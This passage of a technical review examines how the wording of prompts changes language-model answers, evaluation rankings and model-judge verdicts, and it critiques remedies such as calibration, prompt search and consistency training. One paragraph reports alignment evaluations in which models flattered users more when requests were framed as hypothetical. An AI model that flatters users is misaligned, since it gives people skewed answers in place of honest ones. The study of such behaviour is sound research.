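| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

All four intervals include zero, so none of the shifts is statistically reliable. The main finding does not depend on the exact words of the prompts, at least for rewrites of this kind. A change of more than about 6 points is unlikely for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but a fall of 20 points is still compatible with the data for Jev 1.13.

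These are averages, so rewording could still have changed many individual answers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, four identical runs produced conflicting choices on about a third of the original prompts, so four runs per version were too few to distinguish an effect of rewording a single prompt from chance. The grading also differed, since GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the written answers to the reworded prompts, while a panel of other models had labelled the answers to the originals. Li and colleagues caution that the result covers only the rewrites they tested.

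All of these results come from the models' lowest level of reasoning effort. More effort made answers to identical prompts more consistent. The share of prompts without conflicting choices across four runs rose from 65% to 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 65% to 85% for Kimi K3, partly because both models then chose the object nearly every time. Li and colleagues did not repeat the rewording at higher effort, so their results don't show whether more reasoning also makes choices less sensitive to wording.

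In another experiment, they took conversations in which a model had already correctly judged that the object was at greater risk, and edited that judgment before asking for a decision. When they removed the conclusion, dots3-note-prev, a newer model, chose the object in 81.5% of cases instead of 97.1%. When they only paraphrased it, the figure was 91.4%, so more than a third of the apparent effect of removing the information could have come from the change in wording. The paraphrase hardly affected Qwen3.5-27B, which chose the object in 38.8% of cases instead of 39.8%.

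### Rankings and other verdicts

A small shift in evaluation scores matters most when it reverses a verdict, such as which of two models is better. Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of their 23 models before and after rewording. The measure is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. On MMLU, it was 0.98 after synonym changes and 0.99 after changes of sentence structure. The lowest value was 0.87, after changes of sentence structure on SQuAD and AMEGA.

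Most of the ranking stayed the same, although Kostić and colleagues describe such leaderboards as brittle. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped order. On MMLU, between one and three did. Models with nearly equal scores swap most easily, and without reruns of the original questions it is unclear how many pairs would have swapped anyway. Individual models can still move several places, as when GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD after only the sentence structure changed. Such shifts could mislead a buyer who picks the top model from a table, but usually not one who wants any model in the top third.

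Results from tests of political opinion are less stable. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) used ten prompt templates with slightly different openings to test GPT-3.5 on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores left against right and libertarian against authoritarian. When the prompt asked how the model perceived each statement, it scored −1.5 on the left-right axis and −1.9 on the libertarian-authoritarian axis. When the prompt told it to state its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Both results were left-libertarian, but the second pair of scores was more than twice as far from the center. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* cites later work by Haller and colleagues (2024), in which some paraphrases of the questionnaire's statements reversed a model's agreement.

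Alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery, may also depend on wording, but the evidence is thin. A trial in mid-2026 tested 14 models with 26 kinds of rewording, but it used only seven original prompts from three such evaluations, too few to say much about alignment evaluations in general. Rewording changed the flattery scores more than repeated runs did, and the pattern was less clear for honesty and for attempts at persuasion. Neither a model's capability nor the kind of rewording predicted the size of the change, except that presenting a request as hypothetical made models flatter more, especially the less capable ones. However, making a request hypothetical arguably changes the request itself.

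### Model judges

A model judge avoids the rigid scoring that inflated sensitivity in *Flaw or Artifact?*, but it also needs a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tests the effect of rewording that prompt on five judge models. Each model received five wordings of the grading instructions for each of 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, which made 825 conditions, all at a temperature close to 0. Some instructions asked for a yes or no, such as whether a chatbot's reply was interesting, and others asked for a score, such as 1 to 5 for correctness.

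The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' κ, which works like Cohen's κ but for more than two sets of answers. Agreement was 0.89 across five identical runs. Across five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task, although the text gives an overall figure of 0.24.

Agreement depended strongly on what the judge had to assess. It averaged 0.69 for whether an answer was supported by the evidence provided, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue. The contrast was clearest for GPT-OSS-120B, whose κ was 0.85 for correctness, close to the level of identical reruns, and 0.15 for whether a reply was interesting.

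Temperature can affect the consistency of a judge's verdicts as much as wording does. When the researchers reran an unchanged prompt at a temperature of 0.7, agreement between the verdicts (κ) was only 0.39, about the same as when they reworded the prompt at a temperature near 0.

Some of the reworded instructions also changed the standard. One prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable", and its variant asks whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy but intelligible reply passes the first test and may fail the second. Human annotators rated how far pairs of prompts required the same evaluation. The average was 76 out of 100, which is high but compatible with differences like this one.

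The paper also compares GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1. The two models agreed well on objective tasks (κ = 0.82) and poorly on summaries (κ = 0.25). The paper takes this as evidence that newer models have the same problem, but the figures only measure agreement between the two models. Two models can disagree even if rewording the prompt changes neither one's output, so the figures don't show how GPT-5.1 responds to rewording.

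A judge can be unstable on single judgments without being worse overall. On three datasets with human ratings, the judges' scores correlated with the human ones at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the original prompts, and at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 with the best of the five wordings. The choice of wording would hardly matter to a researcher who only wants to know how closely a judge tracks human opinion across a whole dataset.

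A researcher who wants to rank models might notice. The study had judges rank four models with each of the five wordings, on five tasks:

| Task | Average Kendall's τ | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% |
| Dialogue on set topics | 0.83 | 10% |
| Dialogue with a persona | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of short answers | 0.18 | 43.3% |

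Although judges were steadier on correctness than on most other tasks, it comes last here, probably because the four models were about equally good at answering the questions. If they differ by one or two answers in a hundred, a few changed verdicts can reorder them. GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-Plus each came first with some wordings, and Qwen3.6-Plus came last with others. With gaps this small, the test may not be able to separate the models.

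### Voting across wordings

As a remedy, the researchers ran all five wordings and combined the results. They tried taking the average, taking the most common verdict, and accepting a verdict only if more than half of the wordings agreed on it. The strict majority matched human ratings best:

| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five | Strict majority | Majority, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
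| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The strict majority has an advantage in this comparison because it gives no mark when the different wordings produce no majority. This happened for 41% of examples on tasks with more than two possible marks, and these are probably the hard ones. The last column uses the average for those examples, and it beats plain averaging on only one of the three datasets. The simple average looks like the safer choice for someone who needs a mark for every example, and it improves on the original prompt on all three datasets.

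The researchers acknowledge that they did not test running a single wording five times with some randomness, which would have taken the same amount of compute. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking five times rather than from changing the wording.

Voting over five wordings also takes five model calls per example instead of one. To reduce this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, so that the other wordings could be skipped. They estimate that this cuts the average to about two calls, but they apply the classifier's success rate on stable examples to all examples. On tasks with more than two marks, only 44% of examples were stable, meaning that the original prompt matched the majority. With that share and the classifier's reported error rates, the average is about three calls. On yes-or-no tasks, the original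 prompt matched the majority in 94.7% of cases, so there is much less to gain from voting.

### People under the same rewordings

A model judge's sensitivity to wording is a smaller problem if human graders are just as sensitive, but few researchers have checked whether they are. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* compares the two directly, and identifies only one earlier study that related the sensitivity of models to variation among people.

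*Prompt Lottery* also compares its judge models with human annotators. Ten annotators graded 650 items, at least three per item, using the same reworded instructions as the models. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.80, twice the models' average. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72. The judge models' agreement was about 0.5 lower with reworded prompts than with identical ones.

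The people in this test were experienced freelancers with high success rates, and untrained graders might do worse. Unlike the models, they could also remember an item's earlier grade and repeat it. The researchers made sure that nobody graded the same item twice in a row under different instructions, but an annotator could still remember it later. A fairer test would give each annotator only one wording and compare the groups. Still, memory is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the people's score of 0.80 also includes disagreement between different people, whereas the models' 0.40 measures each model's agreement with itself.

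## Why prompts with the same meaning lead to different outputs

Rewording a prompt changes the model's hidden states, but it is not obvious why that change should still matter when the model picks its next token. Liu and Chu offer a mathematical account. They treat the part of the network above any chosen layer as a function that maps a hidden state to the log probability of the next token, then work out how much that log probability can change when a rewording changes the hidden state.

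### A limit on how far the output can move

Call the hidden states of the two prompts h₀ and h₁, and their difference Δh = h₁ − h₀. The gradient g is a vector that gives the rate at which the log probability of a token y changes as each number in h₀ changes. A first-order Taylor expansion assumes that these rates stay constant between h₀ and h₁, which gives

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh = ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ

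Here ‖g‖ and ‖Δh‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. A cosine is never larger than 1, so the size of the change has an upper bound:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖

If the bound is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token nearly the same probability, but if it is large, the two probabilities may be similar or different.

If the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 3.5, so the rewording could make the token about 33 times more or less likely. That happens only if the hidden state moves exactly along the gradient. If it moves almost perpendicular to the gradient, with a cosine of 0.02, the log probability changes by 0.07 and the probability by about 7%. A cosine of 0.02 is the typical size for two random directions in 2,500 dimensions.

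The inequality also depends on the expansion, which is reliable only for small steps. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation of such a complex function may introduce errors. If the gradient changes a lot between h₀ and h₁, the real change can exceed the bound.

### Distances between hidden states

For comparison, Liu and Chu first trained a classifier on small pictures. Pictures of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages, and the classifier became more accurate as this clustering improved. They then tested 11 language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across these layers, but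 not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread such prompts apart, whereas the image classifier clusters similar pictures.

The two sets of distances are not directly comparable, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, so that only their directions counted, but did not scale the language models' vectors. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.98 between them are 2 apart. If both grow to length 350 without changing direction, they are 70 apart. Hidden states tend to get longer in deeper layers, which may explain some of the growth in distance. Liu and Chu also don't report how far apart prompts with different meanings are. If unrelated questions were 200 apart, prompts with the same meaning that were 70 apart would still be clustered.

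The rising bound avoids the scaling problem, because stretching the vectors shrinks the gradient in proportion. But each pair of prompts has only one actual change in log probability, whichever layer is used to bound it. A bound that rises from layer to layer therefore limits the same change more loosely, and doesn't show that the change itself grows.

### Does the distance cause the sensitivity?

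Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, though each family had only two or three models. Liu and Chu got more direct evidence from activation steering. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of a variant, let the model finish, and compared the result with the variant's normal output. In Qwen1.5-4B, on science questions, the average gap in log probability was 2.49 without steering. It fell to 1.66 when they steered a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters, which means a 12-fold difference in probability shrank to a 2-fold one. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

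The experiment confirms that wording affects the output through the hidden states, but this result was almost certain, since copying part of one computation into another should make their results more alike. Copying also removes both the direction and the length of the shift, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Moving the hidden state by a fixed distance in several directions would separate their effects. The remaining gap is a problem for the formula, which predicts no change when the distance is zero. Presumably Liu and Chu copied only the vector at the last position, so the later layers could still use the rest of the original prompt.

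Another of their results suggests that the bound is a poor predictor of the actual change in log probability. When they repeated the calculations for a random digit instead of an answer letter, the bound was higher but the actual change was much lower.

Dispersal, the spread of a model's hidden states across versions of a problem, does carry some information about sensitivity. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports results from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. One probe used a middle layer to predict which problems would be sensitive before the model had written anything. It scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. In a DeepSeek model, a probe that used dispersal scored 0.70. These results are correlational, and the predictions were far from perfect.

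A small change to a prompt can also greatly alter a model's internal processing without changing its answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* examines interactions, which are effects that occur only when certain words appear together, as when "green hand" means a beginner. In the paper's examples, a small change of format caused 60 to 80% of the strong interactions to reverse, more than double or fall by more than half, even when the answer stayed the same.

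### Which edits move the hidden state most

When the original prompt is fixed, so is the gradient, and the distance alone decides which edit has the higher bound. Liu and Chu compared seven kinds of edit:

- replacing a word in the first half of the template with a synonym
- replacing a word in the second half with a synonym
- shifting a few tokens by removing one word and adding another
- moving a whole instruction to the front
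- making typing errors
- adding or removing spaces, capitals and punctuation
- paraphrasing one to three words

In most tests, typing errors changed the hidden state most, followed by spacing and punctuation errors and then paraphrases. Moving an instruction always had more effect than shifting a few tokens. The position of a synonym made no consistent difference across families. It is unclear whether synonyms or shifted tokens have more effect, because the paper's main text and appendix report opposite orders.

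Liu and Chu attribute the effect of typing errors to tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. A misspelled word may break into several fragments, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens as they were. Models also split words differently. Llama 2 7B divides "Elements" into "Element" and "s", but Qwen3-8B keeps it whole, so the same typo could disrupt one model more than another. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not separate tokenization from the other effects of a typo.

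The edits that move the hidden state furthest may not be the ones that lower accuracy most. In the accuracy tests described earlier, synonyms seemed to lower accuracy more than typos did, although those tests used other models and often replaced more words.

### Templates that leave the task unclear

Liu and Chu also measured how much of the variation in the next token's logit (its raw score before softmax) came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. They call this counterintuitive, but part of the variation is a reasonable response to differences in how the templates end. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token. At least four stop right after the last option, where a line break would be just as natural.

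Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that vague prompts cause much of the sensitivity that researchers report. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. On MMLU, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (before any training to follow instructions) averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts and 57.0% with the explicit ones. The standard deviation between prompts was 14.4 points for the minimal prompts and 0.6 for the explicit ones.

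The label probabilities help to explain the difference. When the same model sorted news articles by topic with minimal prompts, it gave each of the four labels an average probability of 0.00025 or less. The researchers took the most probable label as its answer, so tiny differences between unlikely tokens decided the result. Explicit instructions raised these probabilities several hundredfold but did not always raise accuracy. On the news task, all three base models were less accurate with them.

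Pecher and colleagues also trained probes to read the right answer from each layer. In the newer models, the probes did well in the middle layers with both kinds of prompt, peaked around layer 20 and then declined. The researchers infer that the models can solve the task internally but fail when they produce the output. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

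### Preferences for certain answers

A model can be biased toward an answer before it is given a question. Sadrieh summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues (2021), who identified three such biases. Models tend to favour the answer that appears most often among the examples in a prompt, the answer nearest the end, and tokens that are common in general text. Later work found that models also favour particular option letters in multiple-choice questions. One way to expose a bias is to replace the question with a placeholder such as "N/A" and see which answer the model still favours.

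These biases make a model sensitive to wording if their strength depends on the template. Suppose the content of a question raises the logit of A by 0.5 relative to B, while one template favours B by 0.3 and another by 0.8. The model then gives A a probability of 55% with the first template and 43% with the second, so its answer changes even though the content has the same effect in both. Correcting for the preference measured with an empty question reduces this variation, which supports the explanation. Such a bias can't easily explain changes in long written answers, where there is no short list of options to favour.

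### Unfamiliar phrasing

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a more general reason to expect sensitivity to wording: language models learn from language, not directly from ideas. A common phrasing of an idea gives a model more to learn from than a rare phrasing. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied sensitivity to individual words. Liang's summary of the research in *Prompt Lexical Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rare words caused more sensitivity than common ones and that complex sentences amplified it.

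Familiarity is easier to test when researchers control the model's training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small models to play text-based games, using prompts that gave the goal, the situation and the possible actions. After training with one prompt layout, two of the models succeeded in more than 90% of household tasks, but success fell by around 30% when the same information was laid out differently. Training with all four layouts made results more consistent. However, Sadrieh's finding that different phrasings often pull a model's parameters in opposite directions suggests that such training has drawbacks.

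### Grouping by wording or by meaning

Aissi and colleagues also compared three models' hidden states for different prompts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Prompts with the same layout but different situations scored at least 0.99, while prompts that described the same situation in different layouts averaged between 0.38 and 0.55. Even before training on games, these models grouped prompts much more by layout than by content.

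*From Associations to Activations* (2026) points out that hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have high cosine similarity. This could account for part of the 0.99, but not for the much lower scores across layouts. Prompts with the same layout also share their headings and much of their fixed text, which could raise their similarity.

Aissi and colleagues then added a training objective that made the models represent different layouts of the same situation more similarly. On a layout that none of the models had been trained on, the success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than after ordinary training on all four layouts. This is better evidence for a causal role than the steering experiment, because the benefit extended to new wording. The objective may have helped in other ways, since the models also got better at answering questions about the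 game.

Other studies find that models' internal representations group texts more by meaning. In *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), paraphrases of a question lay closer to it than questions that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that texts on the same topic formed compact clusters in 11 models, more clearly in deeper layers. These results are compatible with those of Aissi and colleagues, whose layouts changed far more of the text than an ordinary paraphrase does. Even paraphrases with similar representations can differ enough to change the output when a model is choosing between options that are almost equally likely.

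### Larger models

Liu and Chu tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the largest model that Aissi and colleagues tested has 7 billion. Larger models may be less sensitive to prompt wording, and *Flaw or Artifact?* concludes that modern models are more robust to changes in prompt templates than researchers had believed.

The study of word interactions covers 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Within a series, larger models had more stable interactions, and models trained to follow instructions were nearly always more stable than their base versions. Still, the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (the maximum), which is equivalent to an interaction growing or shrinking by a factor of about 4.5. Liang reports that larger models are more sensitive to wording, but that study measures something different, concentrating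 on the choice of words rather than internal interactions.

A model's design may matter as well as its size. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, had less stable interactions than ordinary models, even when both used a similar number of active parameters. The researchers suggest that a small change in the template can send the same question through different parts of the network.

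## Making models less dependent on wording

Developers can reduce the effect of wording by changing how they use a model or by training it further. Calibration, prompt search and voting take the first approach and leave the model's parameters unchanged, so, as Sadrieh points out, the sensitivity returns when developers stop using these methods.

### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

The calibration method that Zhao and colleagues proposed measures a model's answer preferences with a placeholder question such as "N/A" and corrects for them. In its simplest form, it divides each answer's probability for a real question by its probability for the placeholder, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example, the two biased templates gave answer A probabilities of 55% and 43%. With a placeholder, they would give A 43% and 31%. After the correction, A has a probability of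 62% with both templates.

The correction is exact here only because each template's bias is the same for every question. One correction per template can't remove a bias that varies between questions. Calibration needs only one extra model call per template, however many questions there are. A later version, Batch Calibration, needs no placeholder and estimates the bias from the model's average predictions over a batch of unlabelled questions. These methods need a fixed list of possible answers and a separate correction for each new template or task.

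Prompt search looks for a wording that the model handles well. COPLE replaces the words of an instruction one at a time, in order of their measured influence on a set of trial tasks. ZOPO uses a statistical model to estimate which prompts are worth testing, which reduces calls to the language model. BATprompt adds errors to the input and has the language model revise the prompt until the prompt works despite them. Testing 50 candidates on 200 questions would take 10,000 calls, but afterwards each question needs only one. The developer has to repeat the search for each new task. The resulting prompt doesn't help users who write their own, and the template with the best average performance is rarely the best for every question.

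The third remedy is to combine the answers to several phrasings, as in the tests with model judges. Ask Me Anything, a method from 2022, turns each input into several question-and-answer prompts and estimates how reliable each one is. It needs extra model calls for every input, whereas a prompt search needs them only before the system is put to use. A related method, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning from one prompt. This reduces the effect of randomness but not the effect of the wording.

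Extra model calls don't always help. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) had models rewrite a request before answering it, choose among four drafts, or pass drafts through two layers of four models. With Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, none of these methods beat a single ordinary answer on average. With Llama 2 13B, choosing among drafts raised the average win rate against GPT-4 from 13.2% to 14.8%, in a test of only 40 requests. None of the methods combined answers to different phrasings, so the results provide little evidence about voting across wordings.

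### Training on many wordings

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) can make a model depend on the wording of the prompt used in training. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B with over 450 prompts before and after fine-tuning. Typically, fewer than 10% of the prompts gave close to the best accuracy. In one example, adding the word "Question" to the prompt raised accuracy from 66.93% to 86.27%.

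Their remedy, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT), varies the prompt during training. Ten language models write prompts for a task, and the researchers set aside one in nine for testing. The model trains with a randomly chosen prompt from the rest for a fixed number of steps, then switches to another random one. The table shows results on the unseen prompts, averaged over five test sets.

| Prompt used in fine-tuning | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across test prompts |
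|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.24% | 8.38 |
| One, written by people | 81.86% | 4.78 |
| One, found by BATprompt | 81.56% | 3.51 |
| One, found by ZOPO | 83.32% | 3.61 |
| Many (PAFT) | 87.57% | 1.57 |

The test prompts were new, but the ten models that wrote them had also written the training prompts for the same tasks. Every competing model had trained with a single prompt. The experiment therefore supports training on varied prompts, but it doesn't show that PAFT's schedule is better than other ways of mixing them.

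### Penalising different answers

Ordinary training on paraphrases teaches the right answer to each wording separately. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, also penalised differences between the model's outputs. They worked on voice assistants, where a model has to recognise a request to set an alarm and pick out the time and date. For a request x and a reworded version x′, their method, PPCL, minimises

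L = λ₁ CE(x) + λ₂ CE(x′) + λ₃ JS(p, p′)

CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The λs are weights, and p and p′ are the next-token distributions under the two wordings. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average m:

JS(p, p′) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ p′ᵢ ln(p′ᵢ / mᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. It is 0.06 if a rewording lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.60.

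On average, PPCL recovered 59% of the performance lost to rewording in recognising requests, and 69% in picking out details. It also beat ordinary training on reworded data while using a tenth as many reworded examples. Some rewordings imitated speech recognition errors by swapping in similar-sounding words with different meanings, so part of the gain is resistance to misheard words.

Training a model to answer consistently across wordings doesn't require labelled data. The method in *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains the model towards the answer it gives to most variants of a prompt, and skips examples without a strict majority. It also pulls the representations of uncertain or dissenting variants towards those of the confident ones. If the model is wrong under most wordings, this training would presumably reinforce the mistake.

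### Moving the hidden states

CoIN, which Yan and colleagues published in 2024, works on hidden states. It pulls a prompt towards another wording of the same question and pushes it away from two prompts with different questions, one of which uses the same template. If s⁺ is the cosine similarity to the equivalent prompt and s⁻ the similarity to each of the others, the added loss is

−ln [exp(s⁺ / τ) / (exp(s⁺ / τ) + Σ exp(s⁻ / τ))]

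The constant τ is 0.05. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 for the equivalent prompt, 0.6 for the different question in the same template, and 0.3 for the other question. The loss is then 2.13, and it falls to 0.13 if training swaps the first two values. CoIN therefore counteracts the grouping by layout that Aissi and colleagues found.

Fu and Barez propose latent adversarial paraphrasing, which needs no written paraphrases. They had noticed that the paraphrase with the worst response tended to lie further from the original request in a model's hidden states, although the correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was only 0.36. Their training alternates between two loops. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and searches for the largest vector δ that it can add to the hidden states without changing the loss J on the desired response by more than ε:

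maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

The outer loop keeps δ fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower J(δ). The limit ε on the loss is meant to keep the meaning the same, but a strict limit excludes harmful paraphrases, because they are the ones that make a good response less likely.

The new method's gains were small. In a test with 100 requests and ten paraphrases of each, its worst-case win rate against GPT-4 was 1.99% on Llama 3 8B and 1.59% on Mistral 7B, compared with 1.44% and 0.01% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding written paraphrases to the training data did about as well, at 1.77% on Llama and 1.64% on Mistral, and a consistency penalty reached 3.09% on Llama. A separate experiment with the new method on Llama 3 8B gave 4.98%. Its settings may have differed, but the gap between the method's two Llama results is several times its gain over ordinary fine-tuning on that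 model.

### When phrasings pull in opposite directions

Sadrieh examined how different wordings interact during training. At each step, training computes a gradient for every parameter and moves the parameter in the opposite direction to lower the loss. When a batch contains several wordings, training normally averages their gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings gave gradients of opposite sign on 57% of the trainable parameters. Averaging discarded about a fifth of the gradient's magnitude.

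The 57% conflict rate is less severe than it sounds, because the training datasets had about five templates each, and five random signs would conflict on 94% of parameters. The gradients for different wordings also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. The average of five equally long gradients with that similarity would be about 20% shorter than each one, so the disagreement is moderate by both measures. The conflict was greatest in the early layers, and Sadrieh suggests that it fades as the model's representations become more abstract.

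The loss on a single parameter can be much larger. Suppose three wordings give gradients of +3, +2 and −4. The average is +0.33, so the parameter barely moves. Sadrieh's first method, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for merging separately trained models:

1. For each wording, it sets the smallest 20% of the gradients to zero. Assume that all three values here survive.
2. It adds up the gradients for each parameter and takes the sign of the total. The total here is +1, so the sign is positive.
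3. It averages only the gradients with that sign. The average of +3 and +2 is +2.5.

The result is 7.5 times as large as the plain average. This method is often called majority-sign merging, but the side with the larger total gradient sets the sign, even if it has fewer wordings. If the −4 were −6, the total would be −1 and the result −6, even though two of the three gradients are positive. The method also moves the parameter further than the plain average would in the direction that raises the excluded wording's loss.

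Prompt-DARE replaces the first step by dropping a random 20% of the gradients and dividing the rest by 0.8 to keep their expected value the same. If it drops the +3 in the example, the other two become +2.5 and −5, and the result is −5. Both methods have to store a separate gradient for each wording, so five wordings need five times the gradient memory. Sadrieh made this manageable by dividing the gradients among the available processors.

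### A comparison on four models

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks and templates. The first number in each cell is the average word overlap with the right answer, out of 100. The second is the local variance on solvable questions, where a lower value means steadier.

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
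| One template (average of three runs) | 48.2 / 0.128 | 51.7 / 0.136 | 63.4 / 0.036 | 53.6 / 0.032 |
| Many templates, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Many templates, PAFT's schedule | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
| All wordings of a question in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
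| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

Paraphrase data raised the average score most. Simple shuffling scored highest on three models and PAFT's schedule on the fourth. On Qwen3 0.6B, the score rose from 52.1 with one template to 53.2 with two, 53.8 with three and 54.9 with all of them, about six per dataset. Training with many templates also took more steps than training with one, though Sadrieh's early tests found no benefit from training longer. Choosing single templates by past score did not help on Llama 3.2 1B, where those that had scored best in an earlier run gave 44.9 and randomly chosen ones gave 49.4.

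Gradient merging made the two small models steadier, but the size of the improvement depends on the scoring. Compared with plain averaging over the same kind of batches, Prompt-TIES lowered local variance by 44% on Llama 3.2 1B and 50% on Qwen3 0.6B when a question counted as solvable if at least one answer had a word overlap of 0.375 or more. The reductions were 25% and 35% when at least one answer had to match perfectly. They were only 11% and 2% with scoring by the most probable option, which Sadrieh thinks can hide sensitivity.

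A model that is less sensitive to wording can still be consistently wrong. Sadrieh compared answers to six questions about causes and effects, each in seven templates. Llama 3.2 1B got 20 of the 42 answers right with shuffled training and 29 with Prompt-TIES. But under all seven templates, the Prompt-TIES model said that after getting engaged, a couple "took some time apart" rather than planned a wedding. Sadrieh had picked these six questions because the shuffled model was least consistent on them, so almost any other model would have looked more consistent.

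On the 8B models, merging lost most of its advantage. Sadrieh trained these models with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the parameters. He suggests that merging helped less because LoRA updates lack a common coordinate system, a known problem when developers merge separately trained models. But the gradients merged here are all for the same matrices at the same point in training, so the problem may not apply. Both large models used LoRA and neither small one did, so model size could equally be the reason.

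On Llama 3.2 1B, PPCL's consistency did not carry over to new tasks. Its divergence between wordings was 0.024 on new questions from the training tasks, the lowest of any method, but 0.088 on unseen tasks, slightly higher than with shuffled training. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, PPCL had the lowest local variance of any method. The result on unseen tasks doesn't contradict Qiang and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same kind of task.

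CoIN failed differently. It still grouped equivalent prompts on unseen tasks, but only at the last token of the answer, where training had applied the objective. On the Llama models, the grouping at the end of the prompt, before the answer starts, was no better than with shuffled training. The prompts that CoIN pushes apart have different answers, so a model could satisfy the objective by representing the answer it was given. Sadrieh then applied the objective at the end of the prompt for the two small models. This grouped equivalent prompts strongly at that point, but the models became no steadier, and the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama and 4.4 on Qwen.

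### Were the baselines tuned well enough?

Specialised ways of combining gradients have a mixed record. Two large studies from 2022, by Kurin and colleagues and by Xin and colleagues, found that ordinary training on several tasks did just as well once researchers tuned the weight of each task, and that the gains reported for specialised methods had come from poorly tuned baselines. Sadrieh responded by training several competitive baselines, and acknowledges in the thesis that they gave similar evidence to the 2022 studies. The objection holds for average score, since plain shuffling beat Prompt-TIES on all four models.

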